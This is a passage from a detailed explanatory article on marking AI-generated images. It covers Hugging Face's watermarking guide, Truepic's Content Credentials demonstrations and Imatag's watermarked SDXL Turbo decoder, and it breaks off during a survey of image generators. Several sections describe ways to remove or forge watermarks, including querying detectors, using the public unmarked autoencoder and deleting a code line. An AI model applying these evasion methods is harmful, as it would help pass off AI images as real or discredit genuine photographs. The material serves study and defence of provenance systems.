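# Hugging Face's Content Credentials and watermarking tools with Truepic and Imatag

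## How AI images are marked, and Hugging Face's February 2024 guide

The company Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing open AI models. Developers publish models, datasets and demonstrations there for others to download or try. By 2026 Hugging Face counted more than two million models on the Hub and 1.5 million Spaces, small web applications that often demonstrate a model in the browser. In 2023 and 2024 two companies, Truepic and Imatag, used Spaces to show how developers could mark AI-generated images so that people who later came across them could find out they were AI-generated.

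Many of the image generators on the Hub are open-weight models, including Stable Diffusion, a prominent family from the company Stability AI. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of such a model and run it on their own machine, which makes marking harder. A company that runs a closed image service can mark every picture before the customer receives it, but Srinivasan (2024) points out in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, that the developer of an open-weight model can't see or control what it produces on someone else's computer. When Meta presented its own watermarking method, it cited an estimate by Everypixel Journal that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories.

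The main events fall within five months:

- 5 October 2023: Truepic (2023) announces two Spaces. One attaches signed records of origin to AI images, and the other adds an invisible watermark as well.
- 28 November 2023: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion XL Turbo (SDXL Turbo), a model that can produce a picture in under a second.
- 30 November 2023: Imatag opens a Space that generates SDXL Turbo images with an invisible watermark already in them, a project that Imatag (2024) described in detail the following January.
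- 26 February 2024: a guide to the whole subject, Hugging Face's *AI Watermarking 101* (2024), appears on the company's blog.

### Signed records and invisible watermarks

One way to mark an image is to store a record of its origin in the file, next to the pixels. Truepic's tools follow an open standard for such records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record is commonly called Content Credentials, or a manifest in technical terms.

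Under C2PA, the program that makes an image writes a record about it, including when it was made, with what tool, and what edits followed. A dedicated field identifies any step that an AI system performed. The program also adds a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that no longer matches if anyone changes the picture even slightly. Then it signs the record with a private key, which only the signer holds. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash from the picture, and compares it with the hash in the record. If someone has altered either the picture or the record, the check fails.

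A successful check shows who issued the record and that the file is intact, but not that the statements in the record are true. C2PA says explicitly that its standard is not a way to determine whether they are, so viewers have to decide whether to trust the named signer.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, and C2PA acknowledges that anyone can deliberately strip the metadata. A viewer can't conclude much from a missing record, because adding one is optional and most ordinary photographs have none.

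The other way is to put the mark in the picture itself. Some marks are visible. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 placed five coloured blocks in the bottom right corner of its pictures, where anybody could crop them off. An invisible watermark changes pixel values very slightly, in a pattern that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Because the pattern is in the pixels, it carries over to screenshots and to copies with no metadata. Watermarks differ a great deal in how much cropping, resizing and compression they survive.

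A watermark holds far less than a signed record. According to Imatag, the default watermark in the original Stable Diffusion code carries a 48-bit message, enough for six characters of plain text. Imatag's demonstration watermark carries no message, and its detector checks only whether the mark is present.

A detector's result is also probabilistic, whereas a signature is either valid or not. The detector measures how closely an image matches the expected pattern, and someone has to choose the threshold for a match. If the threshold is too low, the detector will report marks in images that have none. The share of unmarked images it wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1% rate would be good enough for many practical uses. At that rate, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about ten thousand.

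Each watermark also needs its own detector. Google's SynthID detector finds only SynthID, the watermark in images from Google's own models. Someone with a suspicious picture would have to try the detector for every known watermark. If none found a watermark, the picture could still have come from a model whose detector they had not tried, or from one that adds no mark. A C2PA record is easier to check because any software that follows the standard can read it.

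Because these weaknesses differ, it makes sense to use both methods on the same image. If the record goes missing, software can read the watermark and use it to find a stored copy of the record online. C2PA's standard includes this arrangement, called durable Content Credentials, and Truepic's second Space was an early public trial of it.

Microsoft's February 2026 report *Media Integrity and Authentication* supports the idea. It covers signed records, invisible watermarks and fingerprinting (recognising a picture by comparing it with stored ones). The researchers modelled 60 combinations of the three methods under realistic attacks, and The Decoder reports that only 20 reached what they called high-confidence authentication. That level requires either a valid C2PA record that matches the content or a watermark that leads to such a record. A watermark that doesn't lead to a record, like Imatag's,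 would not qualify.

### Marking during generation and afterwards

A developer can add a watermark to a finished image or have the generator produce an image that already contains one. Adding it afterwards works on images from any source, including closed models that outsiders can't modify. Adding it during generation requires access to the model, but Hugging Face notes that it can be more robust because the watermark is created as part of the image. Signing happens after generation, since the program needs the finished pixels to compute the hash. Truepic's *Identifying AI-generated content from open-source models* recommends signing on the server right after the image is generated.

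*A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* distinguishes two ways to watermark an image during generation. A developer can change the generation process without changing the model. Image generators like Stable Diffusion start from random noise and refine it into a picture, and researchers at the University of Maryland developed a way to hide a pattern in that starting noise. Their detector runs the process backwards to recover the noise, then looks for the pattern. Alternatively, the developer can change the model's parameters so that every picture it makes carries the mark. Imatag did this with the decoder, the last part of Stable Diffusion, which turns the model's internal representation into pixels.

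This difference matters a lot for open-weight models. If the watermark is a separate step in public code, a user can remove it by deleting a single line, as Meta observed. To remove a mark in the parameters, the user would have to replace or retrain part of the model, which is more work, though not much more if an unmarked version of that part is already public.

### What the guide covered

The guide begins with fakes then in the news: images of Taylor Swift, videos of Tom Hanks and recordings of Joe Biden. Hugging Face was concerned about people using such material to sell products, assist phishing, mislead voters or manipulate someone's image without consent. It was also concerned that social media spreads the material quickly, before anyone can correct it.

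The guide has nine authors, among them Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite, Derek Thomas and Margaret Mitchell. Jernite, who led Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, had endorsed the partnership in Truepic's October 2023 announcement. The guide is best read as Hugging Face's introduction to tools on its own site rather than as a neutral review. It contains no error rates or robustness tests for Truepic's or Imatag's image tools.

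For images, the guide presents two "complementary" options. Imatag's Space marks pictures as they are generated, using a modified version of SDXL Turbo, and Truepic's tools add their marks afterwards. Each company's Space could also check an image, but only for that company's marks. The Hub also had a general deepfake detector, which needs no watermark and checks the picture itself for signs of AI generation. Hugging Face did not recommend relying on such detectors because it found that results varied with the quality of the image and the model that generated it.

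The guide notes that people can edit the metadata in signed records and describes two remedies in Truepic's system. Certification lets a viewer verify that the metadata is valid, and a watermark makes the information harder to remove.

The guide also explains how to watermark text by making a language model choose certain words more often, in a pattern that a detector can later count. This method needs long passages to be reliable. For audio, the guide points to AudioSeal, which hides a mark in speech and can locate it within a longer recording. It also covers "cloaking" tools such as Glaze, Photoguard and Nightshade, which alter a person's own pictures so that AI systems cannot easily learn from or manipulate them.

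### How open should a watermark be?

The most interesting part of the guide concerns the problem that any watermarking work developers publish also helps people who want to remove the watermarks. Hugging Face has more reason than most companies to worry about this, because its business rests on openness. It argues that openness also helps improve watermarks, because developers can build on one another's work.

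When a developer publishes all the code that runs an image model, including the instruction that calls the watermarking program, anyone who downloads the code can remove that instruction. The guide describes this as trivial.

The developer can keep that code on a private server so that users cannot skip the step. But if the watermarking program itself is public, a user can read it to learn how it hides the pattern and work out which edits will make the watermark fail.

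Even if the watermarking program is secret, an attacker can use a public detector to get around the watermark. They can change a marked picture a little, test it, and repeat until the detector is no longer confident, all without understanding the watermark. Imatag points out that yes-or-no answers are enough for this kind of attack, since an attacker can use them to train a substitute detector and then test changes against it in private. Imatag advises controlling and limiting access to a detector's decisions, and Srinivasan suggests that charging a fee for each query would discourage repeated attempts.

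A secret detector also has drawbacks that the guide doesn't discuss. The public has to trust the operator's result, as Srinivasan notes, and someone has to keep the service running for as long as the marked images circulate, even if the company that made the watermark has closed.

Hugging Face's answer combined open and closed parts, with Truepic and Imatag as its two examples. Truepic kept its watermarking code closed but offered a public JavaScript library for verifying Content Credentials. This library appears to be Truepic's *Content Credentials Display*, a script that reads and verifies the records inside a visitor's browser. Publishing such a checker is safe because verification needs only the public key, which nobody can use to forge a signature. But the library checks the signed record, not the watermark, so it does little to settle whether a watermark detector can be public. Someone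 who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph can strip the record, leaving only the watermark to identify the image as AI-generated.

The guide describes the code that calls Imatag's watermarker as open, and the watermarker and detector as private. This was no longer quite accurate by February 2024. Imatag's page on the Hub lists four watermarking decoders, last updated in December 2023, and a simplified detector from early January, all of which anyone could download. Imatag kept its full detector and the watermark it sells to customers private.

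The mixed design also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Because the calling code is open, a user can leave out the instruction that loads Imatag's decoder and get unmarked SDXL Turbo images. Imatag concedes that anyone who marks enough images with a public watermarker can train a detector on the results, so keeping the detector secret protects less than the guide implies. Evading these hybrids takes more work, which may be worth having, but the guide's claim that they "directly address" the dangers of openness is too strong.

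The guide concludes more cautiously that watermarking is "not foolproof" but can be a powerful tool against malicious and misleading uses of AI. Srinivasan had reached a similar but more specific conclusion in early January. Watermarks could plausibly identify most of the output of popular commercial models, but they would be of limited use in something like an election, where someone trying to deceive voters can choose a model that adds no watermark. Some of the fakes described at the start of the guide are close to this case.

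The guide omits two things. The first is the name of Steg.AI, the company that supplied the watermark in Truepic's second Space. The guide refers to "the Truepic watermarking code", which gives the impression that Truepic made both the signed record and the watermark. Its authors could have known about Steg.AI's role, because the announcement in which Jernite endorsed the project credits the company, as does an introduction to the Space that Mitchell, posting as meg, proposed in *Suggestions for introduction additions*.

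The other is a watermark in Hugging Face's own software. Many developers run image models through the company's diffusers library. Hugging Face's documentation page *SDXL Turbo* lists a diffusers option to watermark every output image. The option is on by default if the user has installed a separate package.

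## Truepic's two demonstrations of signed AI images

Truepic, a San Diego company, has worked on verifying photographs and video since 2015 and co-founded C2PA. On 5 October 2023 it announced two Spaces. "GenAI with Content Credentials" generated pictures with open models and attached a signed record to each. "Watermarked Content Credentials" also added an invisible watermark from Steg.AI, which sells watermarking software.

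### What the partners wanted

Truepic presented the Spaces as a way for people to disclose, from the moment they made a picture, that it was AI-generated. Nick Brown, who led Truepic's technology work, said in the announcement that the company was also keen to examine how signed records and watermarks could work together.

Eric Wengrowski, Steg.AI's chief executive, called trying to recognise AI-generated images "a losing strategy" and described the watermarking Space as the first forensic watermarking tool that the public could use. But he also said the partners were in "uncharted waters" and that Steg.AI would use the demonstration to inform later designs.

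Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face said the work would help users "better manage and annotate" AI-generated media. Jernite's colleague Margaret Mitchell was more explicit about the limits, saying in VentureBeat's *Invisible AI watermarks won't stop bad actors* that watermarks matter most for well-meaning people who want something like a nutrition label on their content. Such a label can help track consent, credit and payment. This was the easiest aim for the Spaces to meet, since anyone who made a picture there had chosen to have it labelled.

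### One image through the first Space

Suppose a user wants a picture of a city street after rain. They pick one of several text-to-image models on the Hub and type a description. The model runs on the Space's server, so the server can sign the finished picture before the user receives it.

Truepic's command-line tool signs the images. Companies can run the commercial version, Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit*, on their own servers after generating or processing an image. The tool needs a private key and a certificate, a small file that links the matching public key to a named signer. A certificate authority issues the certificate and vouches for that link, and Truepic used its own authority. The tool writes the record, adds a hash of the picture and signs the result. Under current C2PA guidance, the record for a new AI image includes a "created" action with the source type "trained algorithmic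 media", the standard's term for the output of an AI model.

The Space then shows the record in an overlay on the picture. Truepic published a screenshot of one such record, for a picture of a city street after rain. It lists the model as stable-diffusion-2-1, an open-weight model from Stability AI, and the signer as "Hugging Face Demo". A viewer can learn from this which service made the picture, but not who typed the prompt.

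The user can take the file elsewhere, and any software that supports C2PA can read the record. If the user edits the picture in such software, it can add a new record that describes the edits and lists the original as the parent. An editor without C2PA support would either drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture.

According to the watermarking Space's public build file on Hugging Face, the server downloads the signing tool from a private link during setup and registers it with secret keys. Setup fails without the keys, so anyone could copy the Space's code, but they would need their own access from Truepic before the copy could sign anything.

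This secrecy is justified, because if the signing key were public, anybody could sign any picture as "Hugging Face Demo" and the signature would be valid. But it limits what Truepic could fairly claim about access. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, a written statement to the US Senate, Truepic executive Ibrahim (2023) said that the company had worked with Hugging Face to "democratize" Content Credentials for any user of open-source models. Anyone could try the Spaces, but developers who wanted to use Truepic's signing in their own services had to go through Truepic, which invites them to "reach out" in its case study.

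### Recovering a lost record

If the user makes a picture in the watermarking Space and posts it on a social network that strips metadata, the picture looks the same but loses its Content Credentials. Ibrahim told the Senate that most social media platforms stripped metadata in 2023, and Adobe Research reported in August 2026 that many still did.

Truepic wanted the Space to show that the watermark could bring them back. It has described the process only in outline, but C2PA's guidance explains how this kind of recovery works:

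1. Before the picture leaves the server, the watermarking software hides an identifier in the pixels.
2. The signing tool signs the watermarked picture. The final signature has to come after the watermark, because the watermark changes the pixels and the hash would no longer match.
3. The operator stores the signed record under the same identifier. Truepic's version also needed a stored copy of the picture, because it returned a signed image.
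4. Someone who finds the stripped picture submits it for checking, and a detector reads the identifier.
5. A lookup service uses the identifier to find the stored record and returns it.

The person who submitted the picture gets back the original with its credentials, but this does not prove that the copy they found is unaltered. If someone had changed a face in the copy, the watermark might well survive and lead to the original. The person could spot the change only by comparing the two.

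For this reason, C2PA recommends checking every match. A person can compare the picture with a thumbnail in the record, or software can compare fingerprints, which are short summaries of how each picture looks. The check also guards against forged watermarks. According to VentureBeat, University of Maryland researchers added watermarks to human-made images and caused detectors to report them as AI-generated. If someone copied a watermark from the Space onto a real photograph, the lookup could return the record of an AI image, and a viewer who didn't compare the pictures might dismiss the photograph as fake.

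A watermark that links to a stored original needs much more upkeep than a record inside the file. A company has to maintain the detector, the stored originals and the lookup service, or no one can use the watermark to find the original.

The lookup also creates privacy risks. A stored record might include details that the creator later removed from the public version, and a viewer who submits a picture reveals an interest in it. C2PA recommends that creators can withdraw stored records, and that software reads the watermark on the viewer's own device so the picture itself doesn't have to be sent anywhere.

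Other companies have since built such services. Adobe documents one for its own watermark, TrustMark, in which a program extracts the identifier from an image, searches Adobe's cloud storage for matching records and downloads them. In the Truepic demonstration, only Steg.AI's detector could read Steg.AI's watermark. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes how Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc later tackled this problem with a browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and fetches the matching credentials. C2PA expects companies' records to be kept in many separate stores rather than one central archive.

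### What the signature proves

If the signature on the picture of the city street is valid, the holder of the "Hugging Face Demo" key issued the record, and nobody has changed the file since. The rest of the record, including the name of the model, is the signer's statement. C2PA makes the same point about the time and location in a photograph's record, for which a viewer may have "only the Signer's good word".

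In this case the signature is strong evidence of the picture's origin, because the same server ran the model and signed the picture, leaving little opportunity for anyone to swap in another. Ibrahim argued that only signing at the moment of creation can ensure the highest integrity in the data. Letting the public use a signing service still carries some risk, because an attacker who found a way to submit their own picture could get a valid signature on it. C2PA advises operators of such services to guard against this misuse.

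A much bigger limit is that the signature covers few images. Anyone could download Stable Diffusion 2.1 and run it at home, and their images would have no signed record, because Truepic had added signing to a server and left the model unchanged. Its case study recommends "labeling content from open-source models", but the method only labels images from operators who choose to sign. Later tools, such as Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* (2025), can sign images on a home computer, but users still have to choose to install them.

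The label is therefore most reliable on pictures whose makers are happy to disclose that they are AI-generated, where it is least needed. Newer checking tools have not solved this problem. OpenAI's tool looks for both C2PA records and a watermark, but the company's *Content provenance* warns that a "not detected" result does not rule out an image from another company's model.

People who take real photographs and don't sign them also face a risk. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the research group World Privacy Forum, warns that when people or systems use C2PA metadata to judge trust, its absence can count against an image. Ibrahim had told the Senate that explaining what credentials do not mean was as important as explaining what they do mean.

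### Was the combination more robust?

Truepic claimed in its announcement that using both methods gave "a significantly more robust layer of protection than would otherwise be possible". It said the combination would help provenance information survive compression and other real-world edits. But it published no test results with the claim, so readers could not tell which edits the companies had tried, how often the watermark survived them, or how often the detector was wrong.

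The section of Truepic's case study called "The findings" also contains no measurements. Its main points are that the two methods work well together and that signing fits easily into a server's workflow. Neither company appears to have published test results for the Space since. Frontify's *Steg.ai watermarking app*, a help page for a later product, states that Steg.AI can match images to their originals after AI editing or format conversion, but it also gives no figures.

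Part of Truepic's claim hardly needs a test, because stripping the metadata always removes the record from the file, and even a watermark that survived only some of the time would recover some records. Whether the improvement was "significant" depends on how often the watermark survived.

According to VentureBeat, Steg.AI used a technique called Light Field Messaging, which hides information in video on a screen so that a handheld camera can pick it up. This gave some reason to expect good results, since a watermark that survives being filmed off a screen should also survive ordinary compression. But that is only an expectation about the technique, and a test of the Space would have been easy to run and report.

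Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. Soheil Feizi, who worked on the Maryland study, said of existing watermarks that "we broke all of them", though VentureBeat does not say whether the team tested Steg.AI's. Less than two months after the launch, Ibrahim acknowledged that watermarks can be very robust while only one platform holds the decoder, but that a public decoder would help people remove or forge them. The Space's watermarking code was closed, but anyone could use the Space to check an image for the mark, which left the mark open to the trial-and-error attack that Hugging Face's guide warns about.

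Other descriptions of the Space were more cautious than the announcement and fit the evidence much better. Its page had an "experimental" badge, and meg's proposed introduction began by calling it a "proof-of-concept Space". Truepic called it a "first attempt" at combining the methods on a generative AI platform in its newsletter that month, *World's first iterations of how to combine multiple techniques for greater transparency*.

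In 2026 OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to images alongside C2PA metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* gives much the same reason as Truepic had, that the watermark can survive when the metadata is lost. OpenAI's decision is evidence for pairing the methods, but not for how well Steg.AI's watermark worked in 2023. A study for the European Commission (2026) found several marking techniques promising but none a complete solution in every context.

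### What became of the Spaces

Truepic stopped developing both Spaces within about six months. According to their file lists, the last code change to both *ai-content-credentials* (the first Space) and *watermarked-content-credentials* was around April 2024, and in each case it was to the build files.

The first Space had 21 likes by December 2024, and the watermarking Space had 39 in January 2025. These counts show little sign of wide adoption, though likes are a poor measure of use because people can try a Space without leaving one.

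Both Spaces had the status "Sleeping" in late 2024 and around January 2025, which means they were idle. The Hub marks a Space that has failed with "Runtime error" instead. A sleeping Space can restart when someone visits, but these two would still need working credentials from Truepic to sign anything.

Their status after that is less certain. A copy of Truepic's Hub page stored in June 2026 also lists both as sleeping, with 18 likes for the first Space and 38 for the other. But a Hugging Face profile page from September 2024 already showed 19 and 38. The June 2026 copy is therefore probably an old version of the page, from before September 2024, although it's also possible that someone withdrew a like.

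Truepic has continued to publicise the work. In May 2024 its case study had a button to try the demonstration. By August 2026 the button was gone, but the case study was still online. A March 2026 post on the company's blog still recommended the partnership among tools for checking whether an image is AI-generated.

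## Imatag's watermark inside Stable Diffusion XL Turbo

Unlike Truepic, Imatag changed the image model itself. Its Space opened two days after the release of SDXL Turbo. Visitors could generate a watermarked picture, compress or recolour it, and check whether the watermark was still there.

### Stable Signature

Imatag started from Stable Signature, a method that Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues at Meta and the French research institute Inria published in 2023. Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a small array of numbers and a decoder turns such an array back into a picture. Every picture the model generates has to go through the decoder, so *The Stable Signature* retrains only that part.

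The researchers began by training two neural networks together. One hid a random 48-bit message in a photograph, and the other tried to read the message after the training program had cropped, resized or compressed the photograph. Once this worked, the researchers kept only the network that read messages, called the extractor.

Next they chose a fixed 48-bit signature and trained the decoder to embed it. They ran ordinary photographs through the encoder and decoder and applied the extractor to the results. They then adjusted the decoder to bring the extracted bits closer to the signature, while keeping each picture close to what the original decoder would have made. This took fewer than 500 photographs and about a minute on one graphics processor. The retrained decoder made most of its changes in textured areas, where people are least likely to notice them.

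The rest of the model stays the same. Meta pointed out in its announcement of the method, *Stable Signature* (2023), that the watermark therefore survives common ways of customising a model, such as teaching it to draw a particular person's dog.

The researchers tested the method on one of Meta's internal image models. They set the threshold so that, by their calculation, only one unmarked image in a billion would count as marked. At that setting, they detected the watermark in 99% of unedited images, 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of images that were cropped, brightened and compressed.

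Meta claimed more than this in its announcement, saying that the watermark would likely remain "no matter how a person transforms an image". The 65% figure does not support that, and the researchers had also found that passing the picture through the original, unmarked autoencoder was a good way to erase the mark. They thought few attackers could do this because a company can keep its original decoder private, but Stability AI had already published Stable Diffusion's.

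### What Imatag changed

Fernandez and colleagues used a 48-bit message so that a company could give each customer a decoder with a different signature and trace pictures back to that customer. Imatag gave up this tracing in exchange for a more robust watermark. Its detector, BZH, classifies images only as marked or not marked, which is known as zero-bit watermarking. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that tracing AI content does not require a message and developers can treat it purely as a detection problem.

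BZH turns a picture into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in a space with many dimensions. The secret key is another direction in the same space. The detector measures how closely the two line up using their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Imatag trained its decoder to make pictures whose direction lay close to the key by replacing Stable Signature's bit-by-bit loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) with the negative of the cosine similarity.

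Imatag also replaced Stable Signature's image-quality loss, which penalised any visible difference from the original decoder's output. It instead used the reconstruction loss from the autoencoder's original training, which only requires a plausible copy of the input photograph. Part of that loss comes from a second network trained to distinguish reconstructed patches from real ones. Imatag could not find a public copy of this network, so it trained a new one.

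Its reason was that the unmarked decoder is "not supposed to be released", so nobody could compare the two versions. That makes sense for a company that marks a model before publishing it, but not for SDXL Turbo, whose unmarked decoder was already public.

The full loss is L = Lᵢ + λLₘ, where Lᵢ measures the quality of the picture and Lₘ the strength of the mark. A larger weight λ makes the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. Imatag trained decoders with different weights and published four, named weak, medium, strong and extreme.

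The last change dealt with resizing, which was one of the hardest edits for Stable Signature. Imatag's detector first scales every picture to a standard size, based on 256 pixels, so a shrunken copy ends up much like the original. But Imatag has to retrain the decoder for each output size. The sample pictures on the medium decoder's page are all 512 × 512 pixels, and it is unclear how well the mark works at other sizes.

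### Adding the watermark in five lines

Imatag's *Watermarked (medium) VAE for SDXL*, the decoder's page on the Hub, gives all the code a developer needs. The first two lines import one component from the diffusers library to load autoencoders and another to run the whole image-generation process. The third line names SDXL Turbo as the model. The fourth downloads Imatag's autoencoder, which contains the watermarked decoder, and the fifth loads SDXL Turbo with that autoencoder in place of the standard one.

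After that, the developer generates pictures as usual. The watermark adds no computing time because the new decoder differs from the old one only in its weights. Imatag released the decoder under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial.

### How a match becomes a false-positive rate

To interpret a detector's score, you need its p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would score as high by chance. The p-value is easiest to calculate for the older 48-bit watermark from the original Stable Diffusion code, which Imatag used as its baseline.

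The baseline detector reads 48 bits from a picture and counts how many match a fixed key. If each bit from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin toss, about 24 will match by chance. Of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) equally likely results, roughly 101 billion match the key in 36 or more places, so about 3.6 unmarked pictures in 10,000 would have at least 36 matches.

If the operator accepts 35 matches, the false positive rate rises to just over one in 1,000. A platform that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 1,040 of them instead of about 360. A rate of one in a million requires 41 matches, and one in a trillion requires 47.

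In practice, a detector may return the same bit for most unmarked pictures, because ordinary pictures have a lot in common. *The Stable Signature* (2023) reports that one bit from its extractor came out as 1 for about 95% of unmarked pictures. A key with a 1 in that position would match nearly every unmarked picture on that bit, while a key with a 0 would match almost none. Bits can also depend on one another, so matches tend to occur together and very high or very low counts become more common.

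A random key would solve this only if the operator drew a new one for every test. The baseline's developers used one random key for every picture, so any chance overlap between that key and the detector's biases affects every test. Nobody had corrected the baseline's output for this, so Imatag calls the p-values "indicative only" and advises "extreme care" in using the baseline to decide whether a picture is marked. The real false-positive rate at 36 matches could be well above or below 3.6 in 10,000.

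Imatag's own detector had a similar problem. Its p-value assumes that unmarked pictures give directions spread evenly over a sphere, but the directions for real unmarked pictures were not spread evenly. Under that assumption, the p-value is the share of the sphere's surface that lies at least as close to the key as the picture's direction does. With many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the key, so this share shrinks very quickly and even a moderate similarity would be strong evidence of a mark.

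Imatag corrected this by whitening the output, a transformation that centres the numbers and removes the correlations between them. It learned the transformation from Flickr photographs and then checked it on 5,000 AI-generated pictures. Correct p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for unmarked pictures, with a tenth of them below 0.1.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far a set of numbers departs from an even spread, and it gives its own p-value. Before whitening, this p-value was 4 × 10⁻³⁴, so chance could not plausibly explain the unevenness. After whitening, it was 0.2586, meaning that numbers drawn from an even distribution would depart from it at least this much about a quarter of the time.

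This is good evidence that whitening worked for typical pictures, but 5,000 pictures are too few to measure very rare errors, such as one in a million. Fernandez and colleagues ran a much stronger test of Stable Signature, comparing 1.4 million unmarked photographs with ten different keys. The false-positive rate closely matched their formula, and below one in a million it was slightly lower than predicted.

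### Imatag's benchmark

To compare watermarks, Imatag generated about 5,000 SDXL Turbo pictures from the captions in COCO, a standard image dataset. It reported image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which measures how much the watermark changes the pixels. A higher number means a smaller change, and a drop of 10 dB means that the average squared change is ten times as large. The comparison included:

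- the 48-bit baseline, at 42.6 dB
- Imatag's marked decoders
- BZH1, BZH2 and BZH3, which add the matching mark after generation at three strengths: 46.8 dB (almost invisible), 43.8 dB and 41.9 dB (slightly visible)
- lamark, the watermark that Imatag sells, at 45.0 dB

On unedited images, marking after generation was clearly the better choice, as Imatag detected lamark perfectly. The baseline and the weak decoder did worst, though both were better than guessing. The extreme decoder only matched BZH1, even though its mark was very visible and BZH1's was almost invisible.

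For the moderate test, Imatag brightened the pictures by half, cropped them by 50% and compressed them as JPEGs at 80% quality. The weak decoder now did as well as BZH1, and lamark beat everything else by a wide margin. The baseline did worse than random guessing, possibly because its bits are uneven. A detector whose output is biased away from the key will find fewer matches than chance.

The heavy test also halved the pictures' dimensions and lowered the JPEG quality to 50%. Only BZH3 remained reasonably reliable, while lamark lost its lead and performed about as well as BZH2.

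Imatag ran the test and sells lamark, which did best in the moderate round, so that result needs some caution. Because lamark changed the pictures less than the baseline did, heavier marking does not explain its win. But lamark is private, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the test.

The baseline's failure is better supported. Fernandez and colleagues tested the same type of watermark with a similar set of moderate edits and recovered only 51% of its bits correctly, when guessing would give 50%. With their own method, Stable Signature, they recovered 92%. They were also promoting that method, but the baseline's code is public, so anyone can check the result.

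The benchmark's biggest gap is that Imatag did not include Meta's original version of Stable Signature. The results show that Imatag's stronger decoders beat a weak baseline, but not whether its changes improved Meta's method.

### Why the demonstration was not secure

In January 2024, Imatag wrote, "We do not pretend the watermarking solution presented in our demo is secure."

One weakness is that the key is fixed and effectively public, because everyone who downloads a decoder gets the same mark. A secure system would change keys often and test each picture against every key it had used. Testing more keys takes more work and makes an unmarked picture more likely to match one by chance. Fernandez and colleagues calculated that, to keep false positives at one in a million with their 48-bit signatures, they needed 41 matching bits when testing against one signature and 44 when testing against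 a thousand. Imatag would ideally use a new key every time, but it concedes that this would make detection impractical.

Anyone can also put the mark on a real photograph by running it through the encoder and then through Imatag's decoder. A positive result therefore shows only that a picture has been through that decoder. Imatag replies that such a photograph has been processed and is no longer authentic. This is a weak defence because the photograph would still show what the camera recorded, and someone who wanted to discredit it could cite the detector's result as proof that it was AI-generated.

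The most serious problem is that the unmarked autoencoder is public, so an attacker can pass a marked picture through it and get back a very similar picture without the mark. When Fernandez and colleagues tried this on Stable Signature, the matching autoencoder erased the watermark while keeping image quality above 29 dB. Other autoencoders had to reduce quality to below 26 dB to come close to erasing it. Imatag adds that an attacker could use the original decoder to extract the mark and move it to another image.

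The detector can fail even after edits that aren't meant to remove the watermark. Imatag says it fails on rotated or mirrored images, although an operator could handle mirrored ones by running the detector twice.

### The substitute detector

Imatag published the decoders but kept the detector private. The medium decoder's page says Imatag cannot release the detector's weights "for security reasons" and instead provides a script that sends pictures to the company's server.

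Anyone with the full detector could also read Imatag's watermarks outside the demonstration, from any picture and whatever the key, and train a new watermarker to forge them. Gesny and Giboulot see the same risk in modern neural watermarks generally, because they have no separate secret key to protect them once the detector is public.

Attackers can also exploit a private detector that answers their queries. Gesny and Giboulot tested two modern watermarks, neither of them Imatag's, against an attacker allowed 2,000 yes-or-no queries per picture. The attacker could remove both with much less damage to the picture than removing an older, hand-designed watermark caused.

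In January 2024 Imatag found a compromise. The demonstration's key offered no real security, so the company could release a detector for that key as long as it revealed little about the full detector. Imatag trained ResNet-18, a small, standard image classifier, to recognise the demonstration's watermark, much as an attacker would. To improve the result, it also trained the classifier to copy the full detector's output on marked pictures. For unmarked pictures, it trained the classifier only to answer "no", which limited how much the classifier could reveal about the full detector.

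The geometric formula doesn't work for the substitute classifier, so Imatag estimated the false positive rate by running the classifier on a million Flickr photographs and storing the scores. A new picture's p-value is the share of those photographs that scored at least as strongly. This method can't measure p-values below about one in a million, and Imatag calls the estimate crude. But the classifier let people check pictures on their own computers, and they could keep doing so if Imatag switched off its server.

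Hugging Face called the watermarker and detector private in its February guide. It may have relied on the decoder's page, which still described the detector as unavailable. Imatag had called the published decoder "the watermarker" in its January article.

### What became of the demonstration

Imatag's Space, *stable-signature-bzh*, had stopped working by about the middle of 2024. Its file list from around that time shows 14 likes and the status "Runtime error". Imatag was still working on it about two months earlier, when the company added another detection script and a program for running the demonstration on a whole folder.

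The Space still showed a runtime error in June 2026, and Imatag's page on the Hub gave its last update as 6 October 2024. The decoders, which Imatag had not updated since December 2023, and the substitute detector were still listed, so developers could still watermark SDXL Turbo images and check them on their own computers. People who don't write code no longer had a simple web page where they could try the watermark.

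Gesny and Giboulot write that watermarking images during generation proved difficult to fit into existing systems, and that industry came to favour watermarks added afterwards, even though these are not reliable for open-weight models.

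## What open image models do in practice

Truepic and Imatag showed that developers could mark images from open models. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular image generators, including ten on Hugging Face, to find out how many marked their images in practice.

### A survey of 50 image generators

The Maastricht University researchers found most of the systems by searching for "AI image generation" on Google and in Apple's App Store. They picked ten companies that run their own models and offer free images in Europe, such as OpenAI, Google and Midjourney. They took another 30 systems from the top search results. These were apps and websites that mostly use other companies' models.

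The researchers selected the five most downloaded open text-to-image models on Hugging Face that had a widget, a box on the model's page where visitors can type a prompt and get a picture. They also selected five Spaces that were trending at the time.

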